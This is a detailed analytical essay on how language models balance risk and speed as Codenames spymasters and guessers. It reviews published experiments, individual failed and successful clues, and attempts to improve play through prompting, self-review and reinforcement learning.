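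For many of these spymasters, breaking the rules was probably a bigger danger than the assassin. An agent that always gave legal clues could rank well even with mediocre judgement about risk. *MINDGAMES* acknowledges that its Codenames rankings mix strategic skill with the ability to avoid errors.

Among the small models in the final stage, RLGaming's agent came first, winning 58% of its 69 games. In2AI's agent won 57% and STARS's won 41%. STARS's agent wrote code to check candidate clues against the assassin and the opponents' words, but illegal clues ended 17 of its 69 games, compared with 4 for In2AI's agent and 6 for RLGaming's. In the unlimited division, another RLGaming entry was the best of the agents that had played enough games to qualify, winning 68% of 75 games.

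Other players' illegal clues ended 34 of In2AI's games. *MINDGAMES* labels these as errors by opponents, but some must have come from In2AI's own partners. If opponents had made all 34 errors, In2AI would have won those games by forfeit. Since it won 39 games in all, it would then have won only 5 of the 31 games without an error, which is hard to believe of one of the best agents. An agent's win rate therefore depends partly on whether its partners gave legal clues.

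*MINDGAMES* reports neither clue numbers nor assassin loss rates for the language models. Its only result on assassin losses is for an agent that isn't a language model. Team GB built a network with about 6.8 million parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of the small language models in the competition. The network represents the board as a set of connected points and learned partly from moves that two language models had suggested. Training on those moves raised its win rate in Codenames from 44.8% to 52.9%, while its losses to the assassin fell from 12.6% to 6.9%. The 5.7-point drop in assassin losses could account for most of the 8.1-point gain in wins, but only if the network went on to win nearly all the games it would otherwise have lost that way.

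The organisers have published the records of all 6,482 Codenames games, including what each player saw and answered on each turn. About 1,360 of the games ended without an illegal clue or a turn limit. A researcher could use these to work out clue numbers and assassin losses, and to check whether spymasters gave larger clues when their team was behind, which the totals from Stephenson and colleagues can't show.

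Such an analysis would need to treat short turns carefully. In a sample game in *MINDGAMES*, the red guesser found two words from a clue for three, then lost the rest of its turn because its next answer wasn't a valid guess. Counting only the picks might make it look as if the guesser had stopped out of caution. The games without errors are also a biased sample, since they leave out most games of any spymaster that often gave illegal clues.

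The organisers also offer a fixed set of opponents, so that newer agents can play under the same conditions. A new agent plays 36 games of Codenames, nine in each seat. These are enough to estimate its win rate roughly, but too few to measure risk. A team that loses 15% of its games to the assassin would lose about five of 36 that way on average, but could easily lose two or nine by chance.

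## Experiments that change the danger or the pace of the game

In early 2025, Hakimov and colleagues put more assassins on the board to see whether language models playing spymaster would change their clues in response to the danger. In a separate experiment, they changed how fast the opponents find their words.

### The set-up

One language model plays both spymaster and guesser and has nine words to find. After each of the model's turns, the programmed opponent uncovers a fixed number of its own eight words, normally one, and never makes a mistake.

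The guesser receives the clue word and the number of targets, but not the spymaster's list of them. It replies with all its picks at once, and may name fewer words than the number but not more. It therefore has to decide where to stop before it knows whether its first pick was right.

The wording of the prompts limits what the experiments can show. The spymaster is told that picking an assassin loses the game and that a clue for more words is faster but harder to guess. Its prompt also lists the remaining words of each kind, but not how fast the opponent is. The spymaster can infer the opponent's speed only after its first clue, from how much the opponent's list has shrunk. The guesser is told to pick the words most closely associated with the clue, and its prompt contains nothing about assassins or the consequences of a wrong pick. The guesser therefore has no reason to be more careful with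 five assassins on the board than with none, so any adjustment has to come from the spymaster.

Hakimov and colleagues tested 14 models under 13 conditions, with ten boards per condition. The software aborted a game if a model broke the answer format or named a word that wasn't on the board, and the win rates exclude these games. The table shows the win rates of the seven models they compared in detail. The standard game has one assassin and an opponent that uncovers one word per turn, and each of the other columns changes one of these settings.

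| Model | No assassin | Standard game | Five assassins | Opponent uncovers nothing | Opponent uncovers two per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70% | 50% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 33.3% | 37.5% | 77.8% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 40% | 30% | 57.1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.5% | 80% | 10% | 62.5% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.6% | 11.1% | 10% | 77.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 50% | 28.6% | 20% | 75% | 0% |
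| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 50% | 14.3% | 11.1% | 80% | 0% |

For the first five models, the exact counts follow from the percentages and the number of aborted games. GPT-4o, for example, won six of eight games with no assassin and three of eight with five assassins.

### No assassin or five

Hakimov and colleagues wanted to see whether models aim at fewer words when the danger rises. All seven models won far fewer games with five assassins than with none. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, from seven wins in eight games to one in ten.

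Extra assassins make the game harder even for a perfectly calibrated spymaster, so a lower win rate doesn't show that the spymasters failed to adjust. On the five-assassin board that Hakimov and colleagues print, the extra assassins replace civilians, so five of the 16 wrong words end the game. A guesser that makes three wrong picks at random will avoid all five assassins only 29% of the time (11/16 × 10/15 × 9/14).

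We can estimate roughly how often a spymaster that changed nothing would win. Without an assassin, the first five models won 31 of 43 games, or 72%. If five assassins then eliminate the team whenever a random wrong pick hits one, the win rate depends on the number of wrong picks per game:

| Wrong picks per game | Chance of avoiding all five assassins | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 33% |
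| 3 | 29% | 21% |
| 4 | 18% | 13% |

The five models won 10 of 48 games, or 21%. In the self-play games of Stephenson and colleagues, the guessers made about two to four wrong picks per game. So we would expect these results from spymasters that ignored the extra assassins. The results would also fit spymasters whose clues usually led to four wrong picks per game, but that became a little more careful with the extra assassins.

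The number of words targeted by each clue would be a much better measure of caution than the win rate. The spymasters listed their targets on every turn, but Hakimov and colleagues report the counts only by model and by turn, not by condition. The closest substitute is a set of transcripts from a single board with five assassins. There, o3-mini opened with a clue for all nine of its words, and Llama 3.3 with a clue for five. DeepSeek-R1 aimed at four words, then three, then three again. Claude and Gemini aimed at two words each time. Only those last two seem perhaps cautious, but they averaged just under two words across the whole study anyway.

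The full counts may be recoverable. Hakimov and colleagues built the game with clembench, a collection of dialogue games for testing language models, and *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) states that all clembench benchmark runs are public. Someone would need to count the targets on each turn and compare turns with the same number of team words left, since clues target fewer words as a game goes on.

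When there are five assassins, a good spymaster would probably aim for fewer words per clue than on a board without assassins, but wouldn't aim for just one on every turn. The team has nine words to find and the opponent in this experiment finishes after eight turns, so a team that never finds two words in one turn always loses. Giving clues for one word on seven turns and for two on the eighth would work only if the guesser never made a mistake.

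The individual comparisons also rest on very few games. If the two kinds of board were equally hard, a drop as large as DeepSeek-R1's would occur by chance about three times in 1,000. The chance is about one in 14 for o3-mini's drop from seven wins to two, and almost one in three for GPT-4o's. GPT-4o did slightly better with five assassins than with one, which is surely luck.

### How fast a team has to be

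The number of words each team must find determines how many a team needs to uncover per turn. If the team moves first and the opponent uncovers one word per turn, the team has eight turns to find nine words. If the opponent uncovers two per turn, the team has only four turns. The team also loses time if its own guesser uncovers the opponent's words.

| Opponent uncovers per turn | Opposing words uncovered by the team | Turns available | Words needed per turn |
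|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 |

Against the fast opponent, six of the seven models lost every game. DeepSeek-R1 won two of nine.

The averages over all conditions suggest why. For each model, the table shows how many words per turn the spymaster aimed at, how many the guesser named and how many of those were the team's. The table includes DeepSeek-V3 because Hakimov and colleagues used it instead of Llama 3.1 in this analysis.

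| Model | Aimed at | Named | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| o3-mini | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

A team that aims at 1.8 words per turn can't find the 2.25 needed to beat the fast opponent, so GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini would have lost at their usual clue sizes even with perfect guessing. o3-mini aimed at more than enough words, but its guesser found little more than half of them. DeepSeek-R1 was the only model that came close to the required pace and the only one that won.

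The averages are only a rough guide to games against the fast opponent, because those games last at most four turns and early clues tend to be larger than late ones. The spymasters may also have reacted to seeing two opposing words disappear each turn, but we can't tell without target counts by condition.

DeepSeek-R1's two wins do not show that it was a better player than the others at this pace. A model with a one-in-five chance of winning each game will lose all ten of its games about 11% of the time, so several of the models that won none could be about as good. The results do show that these models were very far from winning reliably.

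Hakimov and colleagues also use two summary measures. Efficiency is the number of team words found per turn divided by two, capped at 100%, because they consider two words per turn a reasonable pace for people. Sensitivity is the share of its nine words that a team has found by the end of the game. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest efficiency, 95%, but a sensitivity of only 65%, so it found words quickly but games often ended before it had found them all. Claude had the lowest efficiency, 78%, and a sensitivity of 78%.

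Neither efficiency nor sensitivity is suitable for judging risk. A team could have perfect efficiency and still lose every game to the fast opponent, because beating that opponent takes more than two words per turn. Low sensitivity can result from cautious clues that are too slow to win or from a risky clue that leads to the assassin on the second turn.

### Losing the race and losing to the assassin

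In two of the conditions, a team has only one realistic way to lose. Without an assassin, a team can lose only if all the opponent's words are uncovered first. If the opponent uncovers nothing, a team can lose only by picking the assassin, unless its own guesser uncovers all eight opposing words.

The first five models lost 12 of 43 games (28%) to the race when there was no assassin, and also lost 12 of 43 to the assassin when there was no race. If the two dangers acted independently, the models would win about 52% of standard games, which have both. They won 21 of 48 (44%), which is fairly close given the small number of games.

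The assassin losses are striking because a spymaster gains nothing by aiming for more than one word per clue when the opponent never moves. It could give the safest clue for a single word each turn and take as many turns as it needed. The five models still lost more than a quarter of these games, a higher rate than any of the nine models in Stephenson and colleagues' self-play games. Some of the misleading clues may have been for a single word, but at their usual clue sizes the models were taking extra risk without any benefit.

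The spymasters' speed is partly justified, because their prompt says that another team is trying to find its words, and they can't know otherwise when they give the first clue. A sensible spymaster might keep up some speed for a few turns in case the opponent started moving. But it should have become more patient by the fourth or fifth turn, when the list still contained all eight opposing words, apart from any its own team had uncovered.

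Against the fast opponent, the models make the opposite mistake and are too cautious. A team that keeps finding fewer than 2.25 words per turn is certain to lose, so once the pace is clear, it has nothing to lose by adding another target, even if the clue then comes close to the assassin. Together the two conditions give the clearest published sign that language models make both kinds of mistake, because we can judge the size of a clue without calculating the value of every position. The number of targets in each condition is again missing. If the models did aim at fewer words when nobody was chasing them, their assassin losses came from badly chosen clue words rather than from aiming at too many words.

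Across all conditions, Hakimov and colleagues found that most models lost mainly because the opponent was faster. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception and lost more often to the assassin, which is consistent with how it played. Its clues targeted three words on average, and its guesser almost always named as many words as it was allowed to. About a quarter of those guesses did not help its team. o3-mini's spymaster targeted slightly more words per clue, but its guesser left almost one word per turn unguessed, which probably helped it avoid the assassin in some games.

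However, losing to a faster opponent doesn't necessarily mean that a team's clues were too cautious. A team that finds 1.6 words per turn, the lowest average in the table, needs about six turns to find nine words. By then, an opponent that uncovers one word per turn has uncovered only five. A team that loses to such an opponent must have been much slower than usual or have uncovered three opposing words itself. o3-mini lost one such game after aiming at three words per turn on average and uncovering several of the opponent's words by mistake. Hakimov and colleagues count this as a loss to a faster opponent, although o3-mini's clues were if anything too bold.

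### Finding links and avoiding them

A losing spymaster may fail to think of words that connect its targets, or it may think of them easily but not notice what else they connect to. Hakimov and colleagues' word-association boards, which use words from categories such as fish, fuels and musical instruments, help to separate these two problems. On the easy boards, all the words in a category belong to the same side, so a spymaster can name one category per turn and finish in three to five turns. On the difficult boards, each category's words are spread over the team, the opponent, the civilians and the assassin.

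All seven models won every easy game they completed. On the difficult boards, DeepSeek-R1 did best with two wins in seven games, and Llama 3.3 won none. Both kinds of board have one assassin and the same slow opponent. So the models can link several words with one clue when the links are obvious and safe, but they struggle when the obvious clue also fits words they have to avoid.

This comparison also changes two things at once. Spreading the categories out makes the obvious clues dangerous, but it also leaves the team with fewer words that belong together, so even a perfect spymaster would be slower. Another useful test would pair the easy boards with the fast opponent. On a board with four categories, a spymaster that named a whole category each turn would finish just in time, while one that split the categories into smaller, safer clues would lose.

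The other six conditions changed only the vocabulary. Most models won more games with concrete words than with abstract ones, and more with words that have a single meaning than with ambiguous ones. Five of the seven models did better with rare words than with common ones, one did worse and one did equally well, although Hakimov and colleagues had expected common words to be easier. Common words may be harder because they tend to have more meanings and associations, which give a guesser more ways to go wrong.

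These conditions also suggest how much the results depend on the words. With the danger and the pace unchanged, o3-mini won 80% of its games on concrete words and 20% on abstract ones, a larger difference than between its games with no assassin and those with five. Each condition has its own ten boards, so a few difficult boards could account for much of any gap between conditions. DeepSeek-R1 won eight of ten standard games but only five of eight against the opponent that uncovers nothing, even though that opponent is strictly easier to beat.

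There is also no human baseline for Codenames. Schlangen and colleagues report how well people did at four other clembench games, but not at this one. It is therefore unclear whether winning 20% of games with five assassins is poor play or about as well as two friends would do on the same boards.

### Newer models

The models in these experiments are now well out of date. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, August 2026) tested nine newer models on clembench games, including 35 games of Codenames in each of 30 languages. Each score is the share of games completed without a formatting error multiplied by the win rate in those games. In English, GPT-5.4 scored 86 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 55, Gemma 4 (an open model from Google) scored 40, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 26. The best score in the 2025 experiments was 49, by o3-mini.

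GPT-5.4 is probably much better at the game than any of the earlier models, but the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. The newer test used fewer boards and, unlike the earlier one, let the models answer with some randomness. It also gives a single score for all 35 boards, with no breakdown by the number of assassins or the speed of the opponent. GPT-5.4 could have scored 86 by judging danger better, or by finding clues so good that it rarely needed to judge danger.

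## Individual clues that failed or succeeded

A researcher has to look at the clue and the board together to tell a reckless spymaster from a careless guesser or bad luck. Stephenson and colleagues describe several clues from their games, Hakimov and colleagues print whole games with the spymaster's targets, and the records from *MINDGAMES* include the board at each turn.

Single cases like these prove that a mistake happens and can suggest how it arises. They can't show how common it is, because people tend to choose clues that illustrate a point clearly. Stephenson and colleagues call their own observations anecdotal.

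### One strong link and one weak one

GPT-4o gave the clue "picnic 2" when its team still needed PLATE, TRUNK and BEACH. The guesser picked PLATE and then JAM, which was wrong. GPT-4o didn't have to name its targets, but it presumably meant PLATE and BEACH. People have picnics on beaches, but a guesser who has just found PLATE is probably thinking of things people pack for a picnic, such as jam.

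Stephenson and colleagues found that all their language models, as spymasters, repeatedly gave clues that fit one target very well and the others poorly. The guesser would find the first target, then pick whichever remaining word fit best, which could well be wrong. In an extreme case from the *MINDGAMES* records, Qwen-Turbo, a model from Alibaba, gave "fruit 2" on a board whose only fruit was APPLE. The guesser picked APPLE and then tried to pick ORANGE, which wasn't on the board.

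Embedding bots do something similar. A word2vec bot gave "deer 3" for BUCK, BEAR and ROBIN, although only BUCK has much to do with deer. It chose this clue because its rule allows any target closer to the clue than every wrong word.

The games that Hakimov and colleagues print are better evidence, because the spymaster had to list its targets. On the board with five assassins, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave "student" for PUPIL and SHAKESPEARE. The guesser picked PUPIL and then CHAIR, an assassin. Claude could hardly have predicted the guess of CHAIR, but it could have noticed that SHAKESPEARE was only weakly related to "student" and that five of the 13 wrong words left would lose the game. "Student 1", for PUPIL alone, would almost certainly have worked. The team would then have had five turns to find its other five words, which is tight but possible.

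Gemini 2.0 Flash made the same mistake twice on that board, giving clues that led the guesser to a word it hadn't intended. Its clue "theater", for SHAKESPEARE and CARD, led to SHAKESPEARE and SHADOW. SHADOW happened to be one of the team's words, so the turn looks like a success. Gemini's next clue, "science" for LAB and PUPIL, led to LAB and then GLASS, another assassin.

### Why two can be too many

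A clue for two can be too risky if the second word fits poorly. The guesser will then probably miss the second target, so the expected gain is small, and by the earlier break-even rule, even a slight chance of hitting the assassin is too much.

The table shows the highest chance of picking the assassin at which the second guess is still worth making. It uses the invented win chances and turn counts from the earlier examples and counts every wrong pick other than the assassin as a civilian.

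| Chance of finding the second target | Level race | Comfortably ahead | Single-team version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| 25% | 5% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

If Claude's guesser had a one in four chance of picking SHAKESPEARE and otherwise chose at random among the 13 wrong words, it would hit an assassin 29% of the time. That is far above every figure in the table, and only a team close to losing should accept that risk.

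"Picnic 2" is harder to judge because Stephenson and colleagues don't say whether JAM was a civilian or an opposing word. If it was a civilian and the assassin had nothing to do with picnics, the second guess did no harm, because the turn would have ended anyway. "Picnic 2" was then no worse than "picnic 1", and GPT-4o's mistake was choosing a word that connected only one target. If JAM was an opposing word and the teams were level, 2 was probably too high. In the earlier example, the loss from uncovering an opposing word was half the gain from finding a target, so the second guess loses on average if the guesser is more than twice as likely to pick JAM as to pick a target, which seems likely here.

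A clue for three words can fail in the same way on its last word. On one of Hakimov and colleagues' boards of ambiguous words, DeepSeek-R1 found three words with its first clue, then gave "road" for RACE, TOLL and FLAT. The guesser named TOLL, then RACE, then BANK, which was the assassin. Toll roads and road races are familiar, but "road" is loosely connected to FLAT.

This is one of the clearest overreaching clues in the published games because the team had so much time that it could have left FLAT for a later turn. After "road 2", the team would have needed four more words and had six turns to find them. The guesser also named the two good targets first, so "road 2" would very probably have worked.

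### Clues close to the assassin

Some clues would be risky even with a lower number. Llama 3.1 gave "spark 2" when the assassin was BOLT, which suggests lightning and electricity. Stephenson and colleagues don't report the targets or what the guesser picked, so the example shows only that the spymaster took the risk. They say that spymasters sometimes vastly underestimated how closely a clue was related to the assassin. When the clue was also weakly linked to the later targets, the guesser often found one target and then picked the assassin.

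The guesser may also pick the assassin on the first guess. In one of the *MINDGAMES* games, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave "force 3" when POWER was the assassin. The guesser picked POWER immediately, as many people would. "Force 1" would have lost too, so only a different clue word could have prevented the loss.

The records of another game include the written reasoning of the spymaster, Llama 4 Maverick. Its team needed seven more words and the opponents needed five. The model copied out the board, correctly marking TOWN as the assassin, then looked for connections between its own words and gave "country 3" for BIRD, FARM and COMB (as in a rooster's comb). It never compared "country" with TOWN, and its guesser picked TOWN. Being behind justified some extra risk, but even three correct guesses would have left the team four words short of winning.

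The written reasoning suggests that the model looked for links to its targets and never checked what else the clue might suggest. That would also explain "spark" and "force". But the text a model writes may leave out considerations that affected its choice, or describe steps that didn't affect it. The model could have overlooked TOWN, expected the guesser to prefer FARM, or accepted the risk. Asking it to rank all the words on the board by how well they fit "country" would help to narrow down the explanations. A high rank for TOWN would rule out ignorance of the association.

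### Bigger clues that worked

On the first turn of a game between two copies of o1-preview, the spymaster gave the clue "Hogwarts 3", and the guesser correctly picked SCHOOL, SPELL and LION. Hogwarts is the school in the Harry Potter books where students learn spells, and one of its houses has a lion as its emblem.

"Hogwarts 3" was probably a much safer clue than "picnic 2". LION, the target word least related to the clue, is still fairly easy to connect to it for a guesser who knows the books, and few other words on the board compete with it. The closest competitors are probably TRUNK and RULER, which a pupil might take to school. A guesser who didn't know that Gryffindor's symbol is a lion would have to take a risk on the third word, but a copy of the same model would presumably have the same knowledge as the spymaster. None of the embedding bots that Stephenson and colleagues tested could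 have given this clue, because "Hogwarts" isn't in their vocabularies.

The board for "Hogwarts 3" also contains PLATE, TRUNK, BEACH and JAM, so it is probably the board on which GPT-4o gave "picnic 2". If so, the two clues show how a spymaster's options get worse during a game. At the start, a spymaster can look for the best group among eight or nine words. When GPT-4o gave "picnic 2", it had three words left, which have little in common. "Swimming" would suit BEACH and TRUNK (as in swimming trunks), but POOL was on the board at the start and may still have been there.

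An ambitious clue can also be a good choice even if the guesser doesn't find every target. In a *MINDGAMES* game, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite opened with "kitchen 4". The guesser found COOK, FORK and SALT before picking BATH, a civilian. The wrong guess did the team no harm, and they had three words after one turn.

Two turns later the same spymaster gave "break 4" with DRAIN, TRADE, FALL, DEBT and SHIP left to find. The guesser picked STOP, which was the assassin. "Break" fits STOP better than it fits most of the team's words, and the opponents' DAMAGE was also on the board. The team needed five words and its opponents six, so it didn't have to try for four at once. The earlier clue was also for four, but this time the wrong words the guesser was most likely to pick were much more harmful.

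### A pair that the spymaster missed

Overcautious clues are harder to spot because they usually succeed. For example, on an easy board from Hakimov and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, had KILOMETER, FOOT and ATTIC left. It gave "measurement" for KILOMETER alone, then "bodypart" for FOOT on the next turn. On the same board, o3-mini gave "length" for both KILOMETER and FOOT, GPT-4o gave "distance" for the same pair, and both guessers found the two words.

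Qwen could have included FOOT in its clue "measurement" with almost no risk, because no other word left on the board was a unit of length and the assassin was SOFTBALL. Qwen still won in five turns because its opponent uncovered only one word per turn, but it would have needed only four if it had covered both units with one clue. The extra turn would have lost it the game against the opponent that uncovers two words per turn.

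Yet caution probably doesn't explain Qwen's choice. It had opened the same game with "wood", a clue aimed at four words, including CARP, apparently because of "carpenter". Its clue "bodypart" suggests that it interpreted FOOT only as a body part and missed the other meaning. Telling it to take more risks might therefore have produced more clues like "wood" without helping it find the pair.

GPT-4o's play on this board could be a milder case of excessive caution. It used "fish" for GUPPY and CARP and "animal" for MULE and CHEETAH, while o3-mini covered all four with "animal". The single clue saved a turn and carried little risk because no other animals were on the board. But a guesser might not think of a carp when asked for an animal, so GPT-4o's choice is easier to defend than Qwen's.

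### When the guesser is at fault

In another game that Stephenson and colleagues describe, the spymaster gave "wizard 1", most likely for STAFF. The guesser correctly picked STAFF, then used its optional extra guess on HOOD, which was one of the opposing team's words.

HOOD does fit "wizard", so the guesser made a valid association, but it failed to use the number. If HOOD had belonged to the guesser's team, a spymaster who saw the connection would probably have said "wizard 2". The "1" was therefore evidence against HOOD, and the better HOOD fitted the clue, the stronger that evidence was. Stephenson and colleagues say that people rarely use the extra guess unless they notice a connection they had overlooked or want to gamble near the end of the game.

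They suggest that the guesser may have misunderstood its task and kept looking for words related to the clue. o1-mini also showed signs of confusion when the software prompted it to name a word, sometimes answering "yes" or "no" as if it had been asked whether to continue. The problem might then come partly from how the software divides a turn into separate questions. A prompt that reminded the guesser what the number means could test this.

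The failures with "picnic" and "student" were mainly the spymaster's fault. GPT-4o's guesser could have stopped after PLATE, but the clue's number led it to expect a second word, and JAM was a sensible choice. Claude's guesser had even less reason to stop, because its prompt didn't mention assassins. A guesser is less to blame if another reasonable guesser, seeing only the clue and the board, would probably have made the same pick, which seems true of JAM and POWER. CHAIR is a stranger choice, so the guesser's judgement may have contributed, although the weak link to SHAKESPEARE left it without a good second option.

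A spymaster still has to plan for its partner's faults. If the guesser often takes the extra pick, "wizard 1" works more like "wizard 2", and the spymaster has to consider HOOD even if STAFF is the obvious first choice. A spymaster that had seen its partner do this before would have had good reason to look for another clue for STAFF.

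## Attempts to change clue style by prompting, self-review and training

Researchers have tried three ways to prevent the kinds of failed clues seen in published games, mostly using simplified versions of Codenames. They have had language models reason before giving a clue, had them check the clue against the dangerous words before the guesser sees it, and trained them on the results of their clues. They have found it much easier to change a model's clues than to improve them.

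### Prompts that make a model bolder or more careful

*Prompt Engineering ChatGPT for Codenames* (Sidji and Stephenson, 2024) compared several ways of prompting a November 2023 version of GPT-4. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In Self-Refine, it comments on its own answer and then revises it. In Solo Performance prompting, it plays several imagined people who work on the problem together.

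Stephenson and colleagues reported that these prompts typically made the clues riskier or more cautious, but none significantly improved the results. Sidji and Stephenson nevertheless saw the changes in strategy as a sign that better prompts could raise the score.

A spymaster can change its style a lot without becoming better calibrated. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a spymaster in the single-team version often chooses between a clue for two words and a clue for three. As in the earlier example, the team can expect to finish in 8 turns with the clue for two, and a third guess has a 60% chance of finding a target, which saves one turn. The third guess also has a 10% chance of hitting the assassin in 28% of these positions and a 1% chance in the rest. The clue for three then has an expected score of 9.1 in the dangerous positions and 7.6 in the safe ones, compared with 8 for the clue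 for two.

| Spymaster's habit | Average clue number | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Always three | 3.00 | 8.0 |
| Always two | 2.00 | 8.0 |
| Three only in the safe positions | 2.72 | 7.7 |
| Three only in the dangerous positions | 2.28 | 8.3 |

A prompt that made the spymaster always give clues for two words instead of three would make it look more cautious and reduce its assassin losses. But its score would stay the same, because its clues would stop overreaching in dangerous positions and become too cautious in safe ones. To improve, the spymaster has to distinguish dangerous positions from safe ones, and its average clue number doesn't show whether it can.

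The lack of a significant gain is only weak evidence that the prompts didn't help, because scores vary widely from game to game. In Stephenson and colleagues' later tests, GPT-4o's self-play scores had a standard deviation of 6.4 turns. With that much variation and 100 games per prompt, two prompts' average scores would have to differ by about 1.8 turns for the difference to be significant. A researcher would need roughly 2,600 games per prompt to have a good chance of detecting a half-turn improvement.

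Prompts can also change how well the guesser plays. Stephenson and colleagues cite Ozturkler and colleagues (2023), whose prompting method, ThinkSum, improved a guesser's score by 20% compared with prompts that only gave it a few worked examples. A better guesser makes the same clue safer, so the spymaster should aim at more words. If it kept its old clue sizes, it could be too cautious for the improved guesser.

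### A second look at the clue

*Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced Solo Performance prompting, also tested Self-Refine on a cooperative version of Codenames. One round of self-review lowered the average score from 75.3 to 64.4. The score fell both with and without a system message (a general instruction that comes before the task), from 77.3 to 70.1 in one setting and from 73.2 to 58.8 in the other.

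The model reviewed the guesser's answers as well as the spymaster's, so some of the loss may have come from changing good guesses. Prompts can also fail for reasons that have little to do with judgement. A variant of the persona method with a fixed set of personas scored 66.0 in one setting but 10.1 in the other, which is so low that the model was probably failing to complete the task properly.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* uses the six-word game without an assassin, scored at plus or minus one point per pick. The same model plays spymaster and guesser, but it reviews its work only as spymaster. After it has given a clue and explained it, a second prompt shows it both and asks it to act as a critic, judging whether the clue clearly connects all three targets and whether it could lead the guesser to a decoy. The prompt tells it to accept a good clue and replace one that is "risky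 or weak".

The table shows average scores over 400 boards. The last column divides the change in score by the share of clues the critic replaced. This is a fair estimate of the average effect of a replacement, because the experimenters turned off random variation in the models' answers, so an unchanged clue should lead to nearly the same picks.

| Model | Score without review | Score with review | Clues replaced | Change per replaced clue |
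|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.890 | 2.068 | 38.4% | +0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.198 | 1.289 | 85.0% | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.950 | 1.030 | 77.2% | +0.10 |
| Mistral Large | 1.178 | 1.215 | 47.8% | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.990 | 0.889 | 98.7% | −0.10 |

Review significantly helped the two Gemini models. The gains for DeepSeek and Mistral were small enough to be due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with review, but the study marks significance only for gains, so it's unclear whether this loss was due to chance.

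Gemini 3 Pro was the best spymaster before the review, replaced the fewest clues and gained the most from the review. It may have been better at recognising its bad clues or at thinking of new ones. A researcher could find out which by comparing the original scores of the clues the critic kept with those of the clues it replaced. If the critic can recognise risk, the clues it kept should have scored much higher.

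Claude's critic replaced almost every clue, so it can hardly have been telling good clues from bad ones. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* suggests treating such a high revision rate as a warning that the prompt needs adjusting. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and still improved, so the revision rate alone doesn't reliably show whether self-review is helping.

These results provide little evidence about caution, because the spymaster doesn't choose a clue number and always has to connect all three targets, however unrelated they are. On the sample board, the targets are SINGER, TATTOO and LONG, the decoys are WHITEBOARD, ROPE and SOLE, and the clue is "live". In a normal game, a spymaster might choose a clue that covers only one or two of the targets. Here the critic can change only the clue word, and the guesser decides how many words to pick.

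The score also doesn't distinguish a safe clue from a bold one. A guesser who finds one target and stops scores +1, and so does a guesser who finds two targets and then picks a decoy. If that decoy had been the assassin, the second guesser's team would have lost the game. Counting the wrong picks before and after the review would show whether the critic had made the clues safer or had only found clues that covered more targets.

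The improvement may also have come from the second attempt rather than the criticism. Researchers could test this with a control condition in which they ask for new clues without mentioning coverage or safety. If those clues were just as good, the risk checks would not have contributed to the improvement.

### Training on the result of each clue

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earned a high reward. Siu (2022), in *Towards Automating Codenames Spymasters with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with spymasters that chose a set of targets and then one of several clues suggested by word embeddings. Siu left out the usual rule against clues close to a wrong word, so that the programs would have to learn the danger themselves. Each turn scored −1 point and hitting the assassin scored −25. After 100,000 training steps, none of the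 four learning methods did better than choosing at random, which averaged −32.0 points, while a simple rule of aiming at one word at a time averaged −10.4. All four methods did learn to play on a board of four words. The reward was probably hard to learn from because a good clue and a mediocre one both scored −1 when they were given, and because the same action means something different on every board.

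A language model has a great advantage over these programs because it has already learned which words go together. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on single turns of Codenames. They wanted to make the models more creative, not better at judging risk. They simplified the task by removing the civilians and the assassin, leaving only the team's own words and the opponents'.

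For each board, the model writes 32 responses. In half of the training examples, it plays spymaster. Each response then names a clue and its targets, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which isn't trained, makes the guesses. Training makes the clues that scored above the board's average more likely and the others less likely. Comparing clues for the same board avoids part of Siu's problem, because a good clue no longer gets the same reward as a mediocre one. In the other half of the examples, the model plays guesser and receives clues prepared in advance.

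The reward for a clue is

reward = (targets picked / all targets) − (opposing words picked / all opposing words) − (guesses not on the board / all guesses)

A response that breaks the format or the rules for clues gets −1. The guesser may name no more words than the spymaster listed as targets.

Suppose that there are four targets and four opposing words. A successful clue for two earns 0.5. A clue for three earns 0.75 if it succeeds, but only 0.25 if the guesser finds two targets and one opposing word. The third guess therefore pays if it has a better than even chance of being right. In general, another guess pays if its chance of finding a target exceeds

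targets / (targets + opposing words)

counting all the words on the board at the start of the turn.

This threshold changes with the position, but often in the wrong direction. When a team is far behind, with six targets and two opposing words left, the reward favours another guess only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. When the team is far ahead, with two targets and six opposing words left, a 25% chance is enough. This is partly reasonable, because giving opponents one of their last two words does more harm than giving them one of six. But if the opponents are likely to finish on their next turn anyway, the team that is behind has little to lose by guessing.

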